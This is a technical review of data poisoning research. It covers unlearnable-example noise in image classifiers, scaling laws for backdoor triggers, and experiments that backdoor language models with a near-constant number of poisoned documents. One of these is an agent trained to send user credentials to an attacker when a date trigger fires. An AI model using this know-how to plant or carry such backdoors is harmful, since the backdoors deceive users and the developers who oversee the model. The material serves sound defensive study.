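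### Does faster learning mean more damage?

In the two-parameter model, stronger noise makes training faster and the result worse. If the noise feature is s times as strong as the real one, the curvature is 1 + s², and the final output on clean pictures is 1/(1 + s²) of the correct value.

In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for this link by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each of 25 kinds of alteration. They measured speed by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5, an arbitrary threshold. They measured damage by the highest clean accuracy at any point in training, because someone who stops early can keep that version of the network.

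Their scatter plot shows that peak accuracy was generally lower for alterations that the network learned faster. Accuracy at the end of training did not reliably predict peak accuracy.

| Alteration | Peak clean accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four random colour blocks, same for each class | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| Error-minimising noise for each class | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| Error-minimising noise for each picture | 33.8% | 32.8% |
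| Adversarial noise for each picture | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| Random pixels, same for each class | 66.6% | 11.6% |
| Changes of colour | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The adversarial noise appears the most damaging when judged by final accuracy, but stopping at epoch 8 would have given a network seven times as accurate as the final one. People can use early stopping even if they don't suspect an attack.

The correlation could arise because a network that fits the noise within an epoch or two reduces its error before the real features have received much gradient. With random colour blocks, however, more blocks generally meant both faster learning and higher peak accuracy, which rose from 24.5% with four blocks to 66.6% with 1,024, where each block is a single pixel. Some of the correlation may also come from alterations too weak to have much effect, such as the changes of colour, which would leave training about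 as slow as on clean data. The results support speed as a rough predictor of harm across different alterations, but they do not show that making a given alteration faster to learn would make it more harmful.

### Useful features in a network that fails

A network with low clean accuracy may still have learned something about the pictures. In a 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by saving the network after every epoch, freezing all its layers except the last, and retraining the last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. An untrained network reached 36% accuracy in this test.

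| Noise in the training pictures | Accuracy after normal training | Best accuracy with a retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, for each class | 14% | 34% |
| Error-minimising, for each picture | 25% | 40% |
| Autoregressive | 14% | 59% |
| Random, for each class | 10% | 67% |
| Adversarial | 8% | 70% |

With adversarial noise, the features kept improving throughout training even though clean accuracy was below chance. With autoregressive and random noise, the useful features appeared in the first few epochs and then deteriorated. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) also reports that networks learn both the noise and real features early on. It recovers clean accuracy by adjusting each layer's learning rate when the network starts to favour the noise.

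These results weaken the claim that unlearnable data leave nothing to learn, but much less so for error-minimising noise, the kind Huang and colleagues were describing. The best results with this noise were within four points of an untrained network's. The small remaining gradient seems to explain this noise's effect well, while other kinds let the network learn real features but lead its last layer to ignore them.

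### Mixing in clean pictures

The effect largely disappears when some of the training pictures are clean. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared training on all the pictures with training on the clean ones alone. These are the results with noise made for each picture:

| Share altered | Clean pictures alone | All pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
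| 60% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| 100% | – | 19.9% |

The altered pictures added little to what the network learned, but they did not stop it from learning from the others. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (2024) reports that when a network trains on both clean and altered pictures, accuracy on new pictures with some kinds of unlearnable noise approaches 100% within a few epochs, while clean accuracy rises slowly. Once the network fits the altered pictures, their term in the gradient formula is small, so the clean pictures determine most of each step.

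In the two-parameter model, making just 20% of the examples clean moves the end point to θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, where the clean loss is zero. However, the noise in the other examples slows learning. With η = 0.05, θ₁ takes about 500 steps to come within 1% of its final value, compared with 90 when all the examples are clean.

Poisoning a whole class has a different effect, because no clean examples of that class remain to teach the network its real features. When Yu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to one class of CIFAR-10, the network recognised only 2.4% of clean pictures in that class but 94.6% in the others. Huang and colleagues did the same to the pictures of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The network identified those 50 people in 16% of clean pictures, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still often tell whether two pictures showed the same person from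 the 50, because it had learned general facial features from the other people.

Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearnable examples cannot substantially reduce accuracy when only part of a dataset is altered. This fits error-minimising noise but seems too broad as a general conclusion. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), training on a half-altered dataset gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the clean half alone. The method aims to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, by making the classes overlap. The altered images probably continue to conflict with the clean ones during training, so their gradients do not vanish as they do with a shortcut.

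### Ways of training that recover the real features

One defence is adversarial training, which makes damaging changes to each picture. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), these changes can considerably raise the loss on pictures with error-minimising noise, so the network again has something to learn from. The paper therefore proposes noise that minimises the loss after the most damaging change. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, along with their own, which lowers mutual information. All the noise was limited to 8/255, and the columns give the largest change that adversarial training made to a pixel.

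| Noise | No adversarial training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Error-minimising | 24% | 53% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Robust error-minimising | 23% | 31% | 39% | 82% | 86% |
| Low mutual information | 10% | 17% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Simple changes to the pictures can also restore accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that converting them to greyscale raised accuracy under error-minimising noise from 25% to 89%, the same as for clean greyscale pictures. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, heavy JPEG compression brought accuracy above 80% for all eight kinds of noise, including their own, although it limited a network trained on clean pictures to 83%. Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, was less reliable. Huang and colleagues measured 59% accuracy with noise made for each picture but only 18% with class-wise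 noise.

Starting from a pretrained network can help even without a deliberate defence. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 84% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 62% after fine-tuning on pictures with error-minimising noise. A network trained from scratch on the noisy pictures reached only 16%. Training from scratch on these pictures produced a small total change in the parameters, but fine-tuning the pretrained network on them changed its parameters about as much as clean data did.

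The two-parameter model may explain this. If pretraining makes the real feature ten times stronger, so that x₁ = 10y, the output on clean pictures rises from 10% of the correct value to 92%. The noise is as strong as before, but it no longer dominates the gradient. But pretraining is not a complete defence. Li and colleagues also designed noise that overrides the pretrained features by linking them to wrong classes, which reduced accuracy to 14%.

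*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that existing methods also fail on models that learn several tasks at once. This may be because noise designed to predict one set of labels is a poor shortcut for predicting the others.

### What a fast fall in training loss can show

A fast fall in training loss shows that the training data contain a feature that predicts the labels and is easy for that network to learn, but not whether clean data contain it too. When Li and colleagues trained on pictures with error-minimising noise, training accuracy rose both with and without pretraining, but accuracy on clean data rose substantially only with pretraining. Testing on pictures held back from the same collection would not reveal the problem if they contain the same noise.

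Data that is suspiciously easy to fit can still be a sign of poisoning. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes testing for this by training a very simple network on the data. A linear network can fit only about 47% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images and 32% of CIFAR-100, so a near-perfect fit would suggest a shortcut. The test requires some idea of how hard the clean task should be, because a linear model can also fit most clean handwritten digits. The test could also miss autoregressive noise, which is harder for a linear model to fit than the clean images.

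## Why small amounts of poison can teach a trigger

A backdoor can work even when almost all the training data are clean, whereas unlearnable noise loses most of its effect once a fifth of the training pictures are clean. The amount of poison a backdoor needs depends on the strength of the trigger and on whether the network's internal features adapt to the data during training.

### Lazy training and feature learning

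A network's internal features are the quantities its hidden layers compute from an input. In lazy training, these features stay almost fixed, and the network learns only how to combine them. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the features change to suit the task.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the model behaves throughout like its straight-line approximation at the starting parameters. They show that this depends on the scale of the model's output. Suppose the output is k(w² − 1), training starts at w = 1, and the desired output is 1. With k = 100, w only has to rise to 1.005, and the slope of the output changes by 0.5%, so the model is practically linear. With k = 1, w has to rise to 1.41, and the slope grows by 41%. A quantity computed at the starting point gives advance warning:

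(distance from the desired output) × (second derivative)/(slope)²

It equals 0.005 for k = 100 and 0.5 for k = 1. Training is lazy when the value is far below 1.

Lazy networks are easier to analyse because the mathematics of linear models applies to them. But Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional image classifiers lost accuracy as their training became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) also concludes that wide networks that learn features are probably better models of practical networks than lazy ones. The division between lazy and rich networks is coarse. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out that networks that learn features in quite different ways can all count as rich.

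### How poison switches on a trigger detector

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares the two regimes in an exactly solvable model. The clean data form two normally distributed clouds of points, one for each class, labelled 1 and −1. The attacker takes some examples labelled 1, moves them a distance s in a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, and relabels them −1. The formulas below express s in standard deviations of the clean data along that direction.

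The model is a single quadratic neuron:

output = (weighted sum of the inputs) + (β/2)t² + constant

The sign of the output gives the predicted class. The feature t is another weighted sum of the inputs, with its own direction. Training minimises the squared error over unlimited data. In the linear version, which represents lazy training, β is always zero. In the feature-learning version, the direction of t is aligned with the trigger, so t is about s for inputs with the trigger and averages zero for clean inputs.

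On clean data, training leaves β at zero in both versions, because t² has the same distribution in both classes and doesn't help separate them. Once some examples are poisoned, a large t² predicts the label −1, so β becomes negative and the model learns to detect the trigger.

To see how strong this detector is, suppose the centre of each cloud lies 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The clean model is then 93.3% accurate and outputs 0.69 at the centre of the class labelled 1. A poisoned example at that centre is labelled −1, so its initial error is 1.69.

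In the linear model, the poisoned examples contribute about ε × 1.69 × s to the gradient of the trigger weight. The curvature in this direction is about 1 when poison is rare, so by the quadratic law's shift formula, the weight settles near −1.69εs. When an input contains the trigger, the model multiplies this weight by s again, which lowers the output by about 1.69εs².

The detector's effect on the output has two more factors of s than the linear weight's. Its input is t²/2, so its weight β settles near −1.69εs². When the trigger is present, that input is s²/2, and the detector lowers the output by a further 0.85εs⁴. At s = 10, this is 50 times the effect of the linear weight.

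Both effects level off as the model fits the poisoned examples and their errors shrink. For rare poison and strong triggers, the total fall in output approaches

linear model: 1.69 × εs²/(1 + εs²)

feature learning: 1.69 × εs⁴/(2 + εs⁴)

An attack success rate of 50% requires a fall of 0.69. The linear model reaches that rate when εs² is about 0.69, so the required trigger strength s is proportional to ε^(−1/2). With feature learning, εs⁴ must be about 1.4, so s is proportional to ε^(−1/4).

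| Poison rate | Trigger strength, linear model | Trigger strength, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 6.1 |
| 0.01% | 83 | 10.8 |

Feature learning doesn't raise the highest possible success rate. The output for a triggered input falls no further than about −1, the attacker's label. Noise in the clean part of the input still keeps about 1.5% of triggered inputs on the original side of the boundary, however strong the trigger is.

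Overall clean accuracy barely changes in either version, because the change is proportional to ε². The accuracy on each class changes in proportion to ε, but in opposite directions. At ε = 1%, it falls by about 0.56 percentage points in the attacked class and rises by about as much in the other. Monitoring each class separately could therefore reveal a small change that the overall accuracy hides.

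The feature-learning version assumes that t already points along the trigger. A random direction among the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour picture typically overlaps with the trigger by only about 2% (100% means perfect alignment). The detector matters more than the linear weight only if the overlap exceeds roughly (2ε)^(1/4), which is 38% at ε = 1% and 12% at ε = 0.01%. Seddik and Seddik also trained the direction of t at ε = 5%, and the overlap was 95% for a trigger of strength 4 and 64% for one of strength 16. Training can therefore find a suitable direction in this model, at least when poison is fairly common.

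### Checks on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the two laws on pairs of similar classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For poison rates between 0.5% and 18%, they searched for the weakest trigger that reached a 60% success rate and the weakest that reached 90%. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without it.

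These checks are not fully independent of the theory. The researchers measured the average and spread of each class of pictures, then drew 10,000 artificial training points from normal distributions with those values. The experiment confirms that the formulas work for finite samples and realistic correlations between pixels, but it leaves out everything else about the pictures.

They also report success rates at fixed trigger strengths. The table gives their results at ε = 0.5%, with the trigger's length in raw input units.

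| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, length 1 | Attack success, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear | 85% | 15% | 59% |
| MNIST | Feature learning | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear | 94% | 7% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Feature learning | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 66% | 33% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature learning | 71% | 53% | 99% |

According to the theory, the two versions should have almost the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST they differ by 12 points. The models must therefore differ in more than their response to the trigger, so the detector may not explain the whole gap in attack success. On purely synthetic data, the clean accuracies matched at 93%, and a trigger of length 5 succeeded 70% of the time with feature learning and 33% without it.

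In a separate comparison, a neural network trained in the rich regime needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate than one trained lazily. This is evidence that the effect has the same direction outside the one-neuron model.

### Does this explain the language-model results?

Seddik and Seddik propose their model as an explanation for why a near-constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of different sizes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported this result, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

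If the number of poisoned documents stays the same and the clean data grow 20-fold, the poisoned fraction ε becomes about 20 times smaller. The trigger must then be 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times as strong under the feature-learning law, compared with about 4.5 times as strong under the linear law.

The mismatch is clearer if the trigger stays the same, as it did in the language-model experiments. With s fixed, both laws require a fixed poison rate, so 20 times as much clean data needs 20 times as many poisoned documents. Feature learning makes the required rate much lower (e.g. 0.014% instead of 0.7% at s = 10), but the required number of poisoned documents still grows in proportion to the dataset. The theory could fit a constant number if larger models represented the same trigger about twice as strongly, but Seddik and Seddik provide no evidence that they do.

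Their calculation also describes only the final model, at the exact minimum of the loss. It doesn't model the training steps, so it can't predict how many poisoned documents a language model must encounter before it learns the trigger. It doesn't explain how a network would find the right feature from a few hundred examples either, because the main theorem takes that feature as given.

Clarke and colleagues showed in fine-tuning experiments that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In their regression model, if the task feature is ten times as strong as the trigger feature and training uses only poisoned examples, the trigger accounts for about 1% of the learned behaviour. Adding clean examples of the same task raises this share, but adding clean data from an unrelated task would not. The ratio of clean to poisoned examples is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

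### When a stronger trigger makes a weaker backdoor

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. In practice, an attacker may be free to choose the training trigger but face a limit on the test trigger, such as the size of a sticker on a road sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study this case for linear classifiers, including logistic regression, in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They prove that with a fixed test trigger, attack success peaks at a finite strength of the training trigger.

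For the squared loss, the weight that the model gives to the trigger is greatest when

s² = (1 + a)/(εb × [1 + (1 − ε)a])

Here a (τg_μμ in the paper) measures how readily the model responds to the difference between the classes, and b (τg_vv) measures how readily it responds to the trigger. With weak regularisation, b is about 1 divided by the variance of the clean data in the trigger direction. If a = b = 1 and ε = 0.05, then s² = 2/(0.05 × 1.95) ≈ 20.5, so the best training strength s is about 4.5.

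The weight the model learns for the trigger peaks at intermediate trigger strength. A weak trigger leads to a small weight because it adds little to the gradient. A very strong trigger needs only a small weight to bring the model's output on poisoned examples up to the attacker's label. In logistic regression, examples that the model classifies confidently produce almost no gradient, so training then stops increasing the weight.

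The table continues the example with a = b = 1 and ε = 5%. It shows how much the model's output changes for a test trigger of strength 1 and for one as strong as the training trigger.

| Training strength | Change in output, test strength 1 | Change in output, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.4 |

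The middle column rises and then falls, as Flynn and colleagues predict, while the last column keeps rising towards a ceiling, as in Seddik and Seddik's model. The two results are compatible because the papers hold different quantities fixed. In Seddik and Seddik's formula for the linear model, the trigger weight also peaks, at a strength of about 4.6 for the same signal strength and poison rate. The curvature β of their detector peaks at a lower strength, about 2.6. A feature-learning model would therefore also have a finite best training strength against a fixed test trigger.

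Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in an 18-layer network that distinguished aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The trigger was a patch of 2 × 2 pixels. At test time its length was 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 14% of its full range. They varied the trigger's length in training from 0 to 1.5 and averaged the results over 25 runs. As the training length increased, attack success rose and then declined.

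Clean accuracy rose as the training trigger became stronger. At zero strength, the poisoned pictures are just aeroplanes labelled as cars, which contradict the clean data. A strong trigger lets the model fit the poisoned pictures separately, so they interfere less with what it learns about ordinary aeroplanes.

In the theory, this gain requires a finite dataset. Poison with a weak trigger shortens the part of the weights that separates the clean classes, which alone would not change the sign of any output. But the weights also contain random error from the limited sample, and this error can change the sign more easily when the useful part is shorter. In logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the random error accounted for about 20% of the output's variance. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, so their model lacks this error.

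Flynn and colleagues also prove, for the squared loss, that the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which the clean data vary least. The 18-layer network showed the same tendency. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same result, although they write that triggers in directions of high variance are easier for the attacker. The formula measures the trigger in standard deviations of the clean data, so a trigger of a given length has a larger effect where the data vary less. This also fits the quadratic law, since a linear model's loss is flattest in directions where the inputs vary little.

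### Backdoors from a single example

Lazy training makes backdoors harder in Seddik and Seddik's model, but it does not prevent them. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) looks for the cause of the vulnerability in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training example influences the prediction for another input and stays fixed in lazy training. The paper conjectures that distant examples have more influence under this kernel than under the Laplace kernel, a common alternative in which influence fades quickly with distance. In a small artificial example, one poisoned point flipped the prediction for only one triggered test point under the Laplace kernel, while the tangent kernel was more vulnerable.

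Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned example can be enough. Their attacker knows none of the individual clean examples, but does know the following:

- the number of clean examples, n, and the greatest length of any input, R
- the learning algorithm, the type of model and the strength of regularisation
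- a limit on the size of the model's outputs

For linear classifiers, the proof compares the largest pull from the clean data with the pull from the poison. Let τ be the largest cosine between the poison's direction and any clean input. The clean examples' total pull against the poison is at most about nτR. If the poisoned input is longer than that, training cannot converge until the model gives that input the attacker's label. When there are many dimensions, a random poison direction is nearly at right angles to every clean input, so τ is small.

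With 50,000 clean examples and 3,072 inputs, τ is about 0.09 for a random direction, so the poison would still have to be over 4,000 times as long as the longest clean example. The required length grows almost in proportion to n, or to 1/ε for a single poisoned example. This growth is faster than under either of Seddik and Seddik's laws because the theorem allows for every clean example opposing the poison at once.

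The requirement is much weaker if the clean data never vary in the poison's direction, as with a pixel that is always black. Only the regularisation then opposes the poison, and a fixed length is enough for any n. Peinemann and colleagues prove that, in this case, the poisoned linear model behaves exactly like a clean one on all clean inputs. The fixed length depends on their loss summing the errors over all examples. If the loss averaged them with the same regularisation penalty, a single example would count for less as n grew, and the required length would increase with √n, which is the ε^(−1/2) law again.

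Their theorem for deep ReLU networks further assumes that the layers are very wide, have no constant terms and keep their weights close to their random starting values, so it applies mainly to lazy training. The attacker must also know how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned input. Doubling an input doubles the output in a network without constant terms, so once the network has learned the poisoned example, adding a large enough copy of it to a test input determines the sign of the output.

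In experiments on five classification datasets, the poisons could be far shorter than the theorems require. One poisoned example was enough to give every triggered test input the attacker's label, with at most a modest drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean picture, but the trigger added at test time was about four times as long. Peinemann and colleagues did not test whether a filter would catch such inputs.

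## How language models acquire and lose backdoors

In experiments, the number of poisoned documents a language model must train on before it learns a trigger depends surprisingly little on how much clean text the training data contains.

### Poisoned documents during pretraining

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla law, and also tried half and double this amount for the two smaller sizes. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the clean text and ran every combination with three random seeds.

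The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A gap above 50 means visibly degraded text. At every model size, the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Training tokens per poisoned document |
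|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion |

A summary by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, shows when the backdoor appears. With 250 poisoned documents, the perplexity gap stayed near zero until about 45% of training in the 2-billion-parameter model, 55–60% in the two largest models and 75% in the smallest. With 500 documents, it began to rise at 20–25% of training in all four. The rise always began after the model had trained on roughly 100 to 200 poisoned documents, so the runs with only 100 ended at about the point where the gap began to rise in the others.

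In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, the perplexity of triggered text rose from under 30 to between 450 and 600 as the models trained on about 100 more poisoned documents. Perplexity exaggerates the jump because it is the exponential of the average loss. Raising the loss from 3 to 4 adds about 35 to perplexity, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds about 255.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (*Train Once, Answer All*, 2025) independently confirmed that poisoned pretraining data can install backdoors. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and conducted ten experiments during that single run. One experiment reproduced two earlier backdoors, which make a model write gibberish or reveal its prompt. But the poison made up about 0.1% of the tokens, so this result does not test whether a few hundred documents are enough to install a backdoor.

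### Why the count can matter more than the share

A linear model with a separate input for the trigger is an example of how the proportion of poisoned data could become irrelevant. If that input is zero in every clean example, training steps on clean data leave its weight unchanged, and each step on poisoned data removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 2%, the model needs 114 poisoned steps to remove 90% of the error, however many clean steps come between them.

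In real training, clean text probably erases some of what the model has learned about the trigger. Suppose each poisoned document closes 2% of the gap between the backdoor's current weight and its full value, and the clean text before the next one erases a fraction f of the progress. The weight then levels off at about 91% of its full value if f is 0.2%, but only about 50% if f is 2%. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 20 times as much clean text between poisoned documents as the smallest model, yet it learned the backdoor from a similar number of poisoned documents.

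Either the model forgets very little over a billion tokens, or larger models learn enough more from each document to make up for the extra forgetting. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models generally need fewer examples. Their experiment cannot fully separate these explanations because it varied the amount of clean text independently of model size only for the two smaller sizes, and only over a fourfold range. Within that range, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text.

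### Density, gradient steps and learning rate

To study the learning process with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints, from about halfway through its original run. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Each batch contained 1,024 text sequences. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in a poisoned batch, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

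When the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch was fixed, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen, regardless of how many clean batches came in between. When that share was higher, reaching the same success rate took more poisoned sequences but slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that adding more poisoned sequences to each step only partly makes up for having fewer steps.

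Adam, the optimiser used for Pythia, could produce this pattern. After a run of near-zero gradients, the size of Adam's next step hardly depends on the size of the next gradient, so a batch with 512 poisoned sequences may move the trigger's parameters only slightly further than a batch with 102. This effect hardly matters when a few hundred poisoned documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, because almost every one falls in a different batch.

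Longer clean training did not make Pythia harder to poison. The researchers took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into the 143,000-step run and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. They needed about as many batches when each kept its original learning rate, although the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, which had the highest learning rate. The test counted only whole batches, so it could miss moderate differences.

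In a finer test, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples to switch to German after a trigger. Raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. If progress per example were proportional to the learning rate, about six would have been enough. The number actually fell by a factor of 4.5, which is close to the square root of 16. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. A figure such as 250 documents therefore applies only to a particular training recipe.

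### Counts and contrast in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

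With 20 poisoned examples, the formula predicts 61% success for n = 1,000 and 49% for n = 100,000. Three or four more poisoned examples would make up the difference. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. The formulas describe the weak effect of dataset size better than they predict the number of poisoned examples needed.

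In the Llama experiments, every poisoned example had a clean counterpart, a harmful request without the trigger that the model learned to refuse. A fine-tuning experiment by Clarke and colleagues shows how much such contrast can matter. They instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and their prompts all mentioned the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German.

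The researchers then added 100,000 similar but clean lists, written without the German instruction, for other names or for none. With these, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them without clean lists produced German responses to at most 4% of prompts that mentioned Michael. When the dataset was fixed at 30,000 lists, this rate peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero with all of them poisoned. The backdoor is unusual because the training examples do not display the behaviour.

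In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the two amounts separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. They trained Qwen3-4B as a software agent, which carries out tasks by running commands. When the date reached a chosen year, the backdoor made the agent run an extra command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

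No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. In one setting, four runs ended with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The amount of clean data mainly determined whether the backdoor stayed specific to its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. These runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, so they provide much less evidence about heavy dilution than the experiments with up to 100,000 examples do.

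The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor ranges from under 100 for a switch to German to about 1,000 for a hidden command. This number stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows, but it varies with the behaviour, model and learning rate.

### Early and late poison

Souly and colleagues shuffled the poison into the clean data in most of their fine-tuning runs. In others, they put all of it at the beginning or the end. A hundred or more poisoned examples at the end worked well at a constant learning rate, but smaller numbers did not.

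The researchers give two accounts of how well early poison works. In the text of an appendix, they write that 20 poisoned examples are enough to implant a backdoor at the beginning of training but not at the end. They infer that clean fine-tuning makes a model harder to poison but doesn't fully remove a backdoor it has already learned. In a figure caption in the same appendix, however, they call poison at the beginning "mostly ineffective" and shuffled poison the most successful. Both statements could be true if 20 early examples leave a weak backdoor and 20 late ones leave none, but the text doesn't include the success rates needed to check this.

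Placement also changes how many gradient steps include poisoned examples. With a batch size of 32, a block of 100 poisoned examples and their 100 clean counterparts takes about six steps, and a block of 20 with its 20 clean counterparts takes barely more than one. If the same 100 poisoned examples were scattered among 10,000 examples, they would appear in about 86 batches. Shuffled poison may therefore work better because it reaches the model in more steps, rather than because of when it arrives.

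Poison at the end of training became ineffective when the researchers lowered the learning rate steadily to zero over the run. The block of 200 examples would fall in the last 2% of such a run, where the learning rate averages only 1% of its starting value.

### What happens when the poison stops

To measure how a backdoor decays, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then on clean batches for the remaining 995 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. With logarithmic decay, a backdoor that loses 10 percentage points between steps 10 and 100 loses another 10 by step 1,000 and another 10 by step 10,000. The experiment used the lowest learning rate of the run, which slows forgetting as well as learning.

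If the backdoor lay along a single direction of the loss landscape, it would fade exponentially during training. Its decline could be logarithmic if it is spread over directions whose curvatures differ by many orders of magnitude, because training removes the part in the most sharply curved directions first. Each tenfold increase in training time would then remove the part in the next tenfold range of curvatures, and the amount removed would be the same each time if the backdoor were spread equally across these ranges. This explanation is a conjecture because the researchers did not measure curvature.

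They also trained on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after three other mixtures of poison. All three backdoors started this clean training near 100% success and weakened slowly, but at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a measurement at one point in clean training may not show which backdoor will last longer.

The effect of ordinary text on a model also fades during pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked individual batches and found that their likelihood rose sharply just after the model trained on them, then lost much of the gain. Watermarks they added to the training data were easier to detect if the model trained on them late in pretraining.

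When the poisoned examples came first, further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the Llama backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Souly and colleagues report this clean fine-tuning as 32,000 steps, but 100,000 examples at their batch size of 32 would take about 3,100.

Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers brought the success rate close to zero in 250 steps. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%, but even 1,000 did not remove the behaviour entirely. This is an easy case for a defender, because training on these examples directly penalises answering in German. The 72 models with the gibberish backdoor were not fine-tuned, so their results show only that pretraining installs the backdoor.

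### Backdoors that survive post-training

Developers normally turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent in several stages, together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks.

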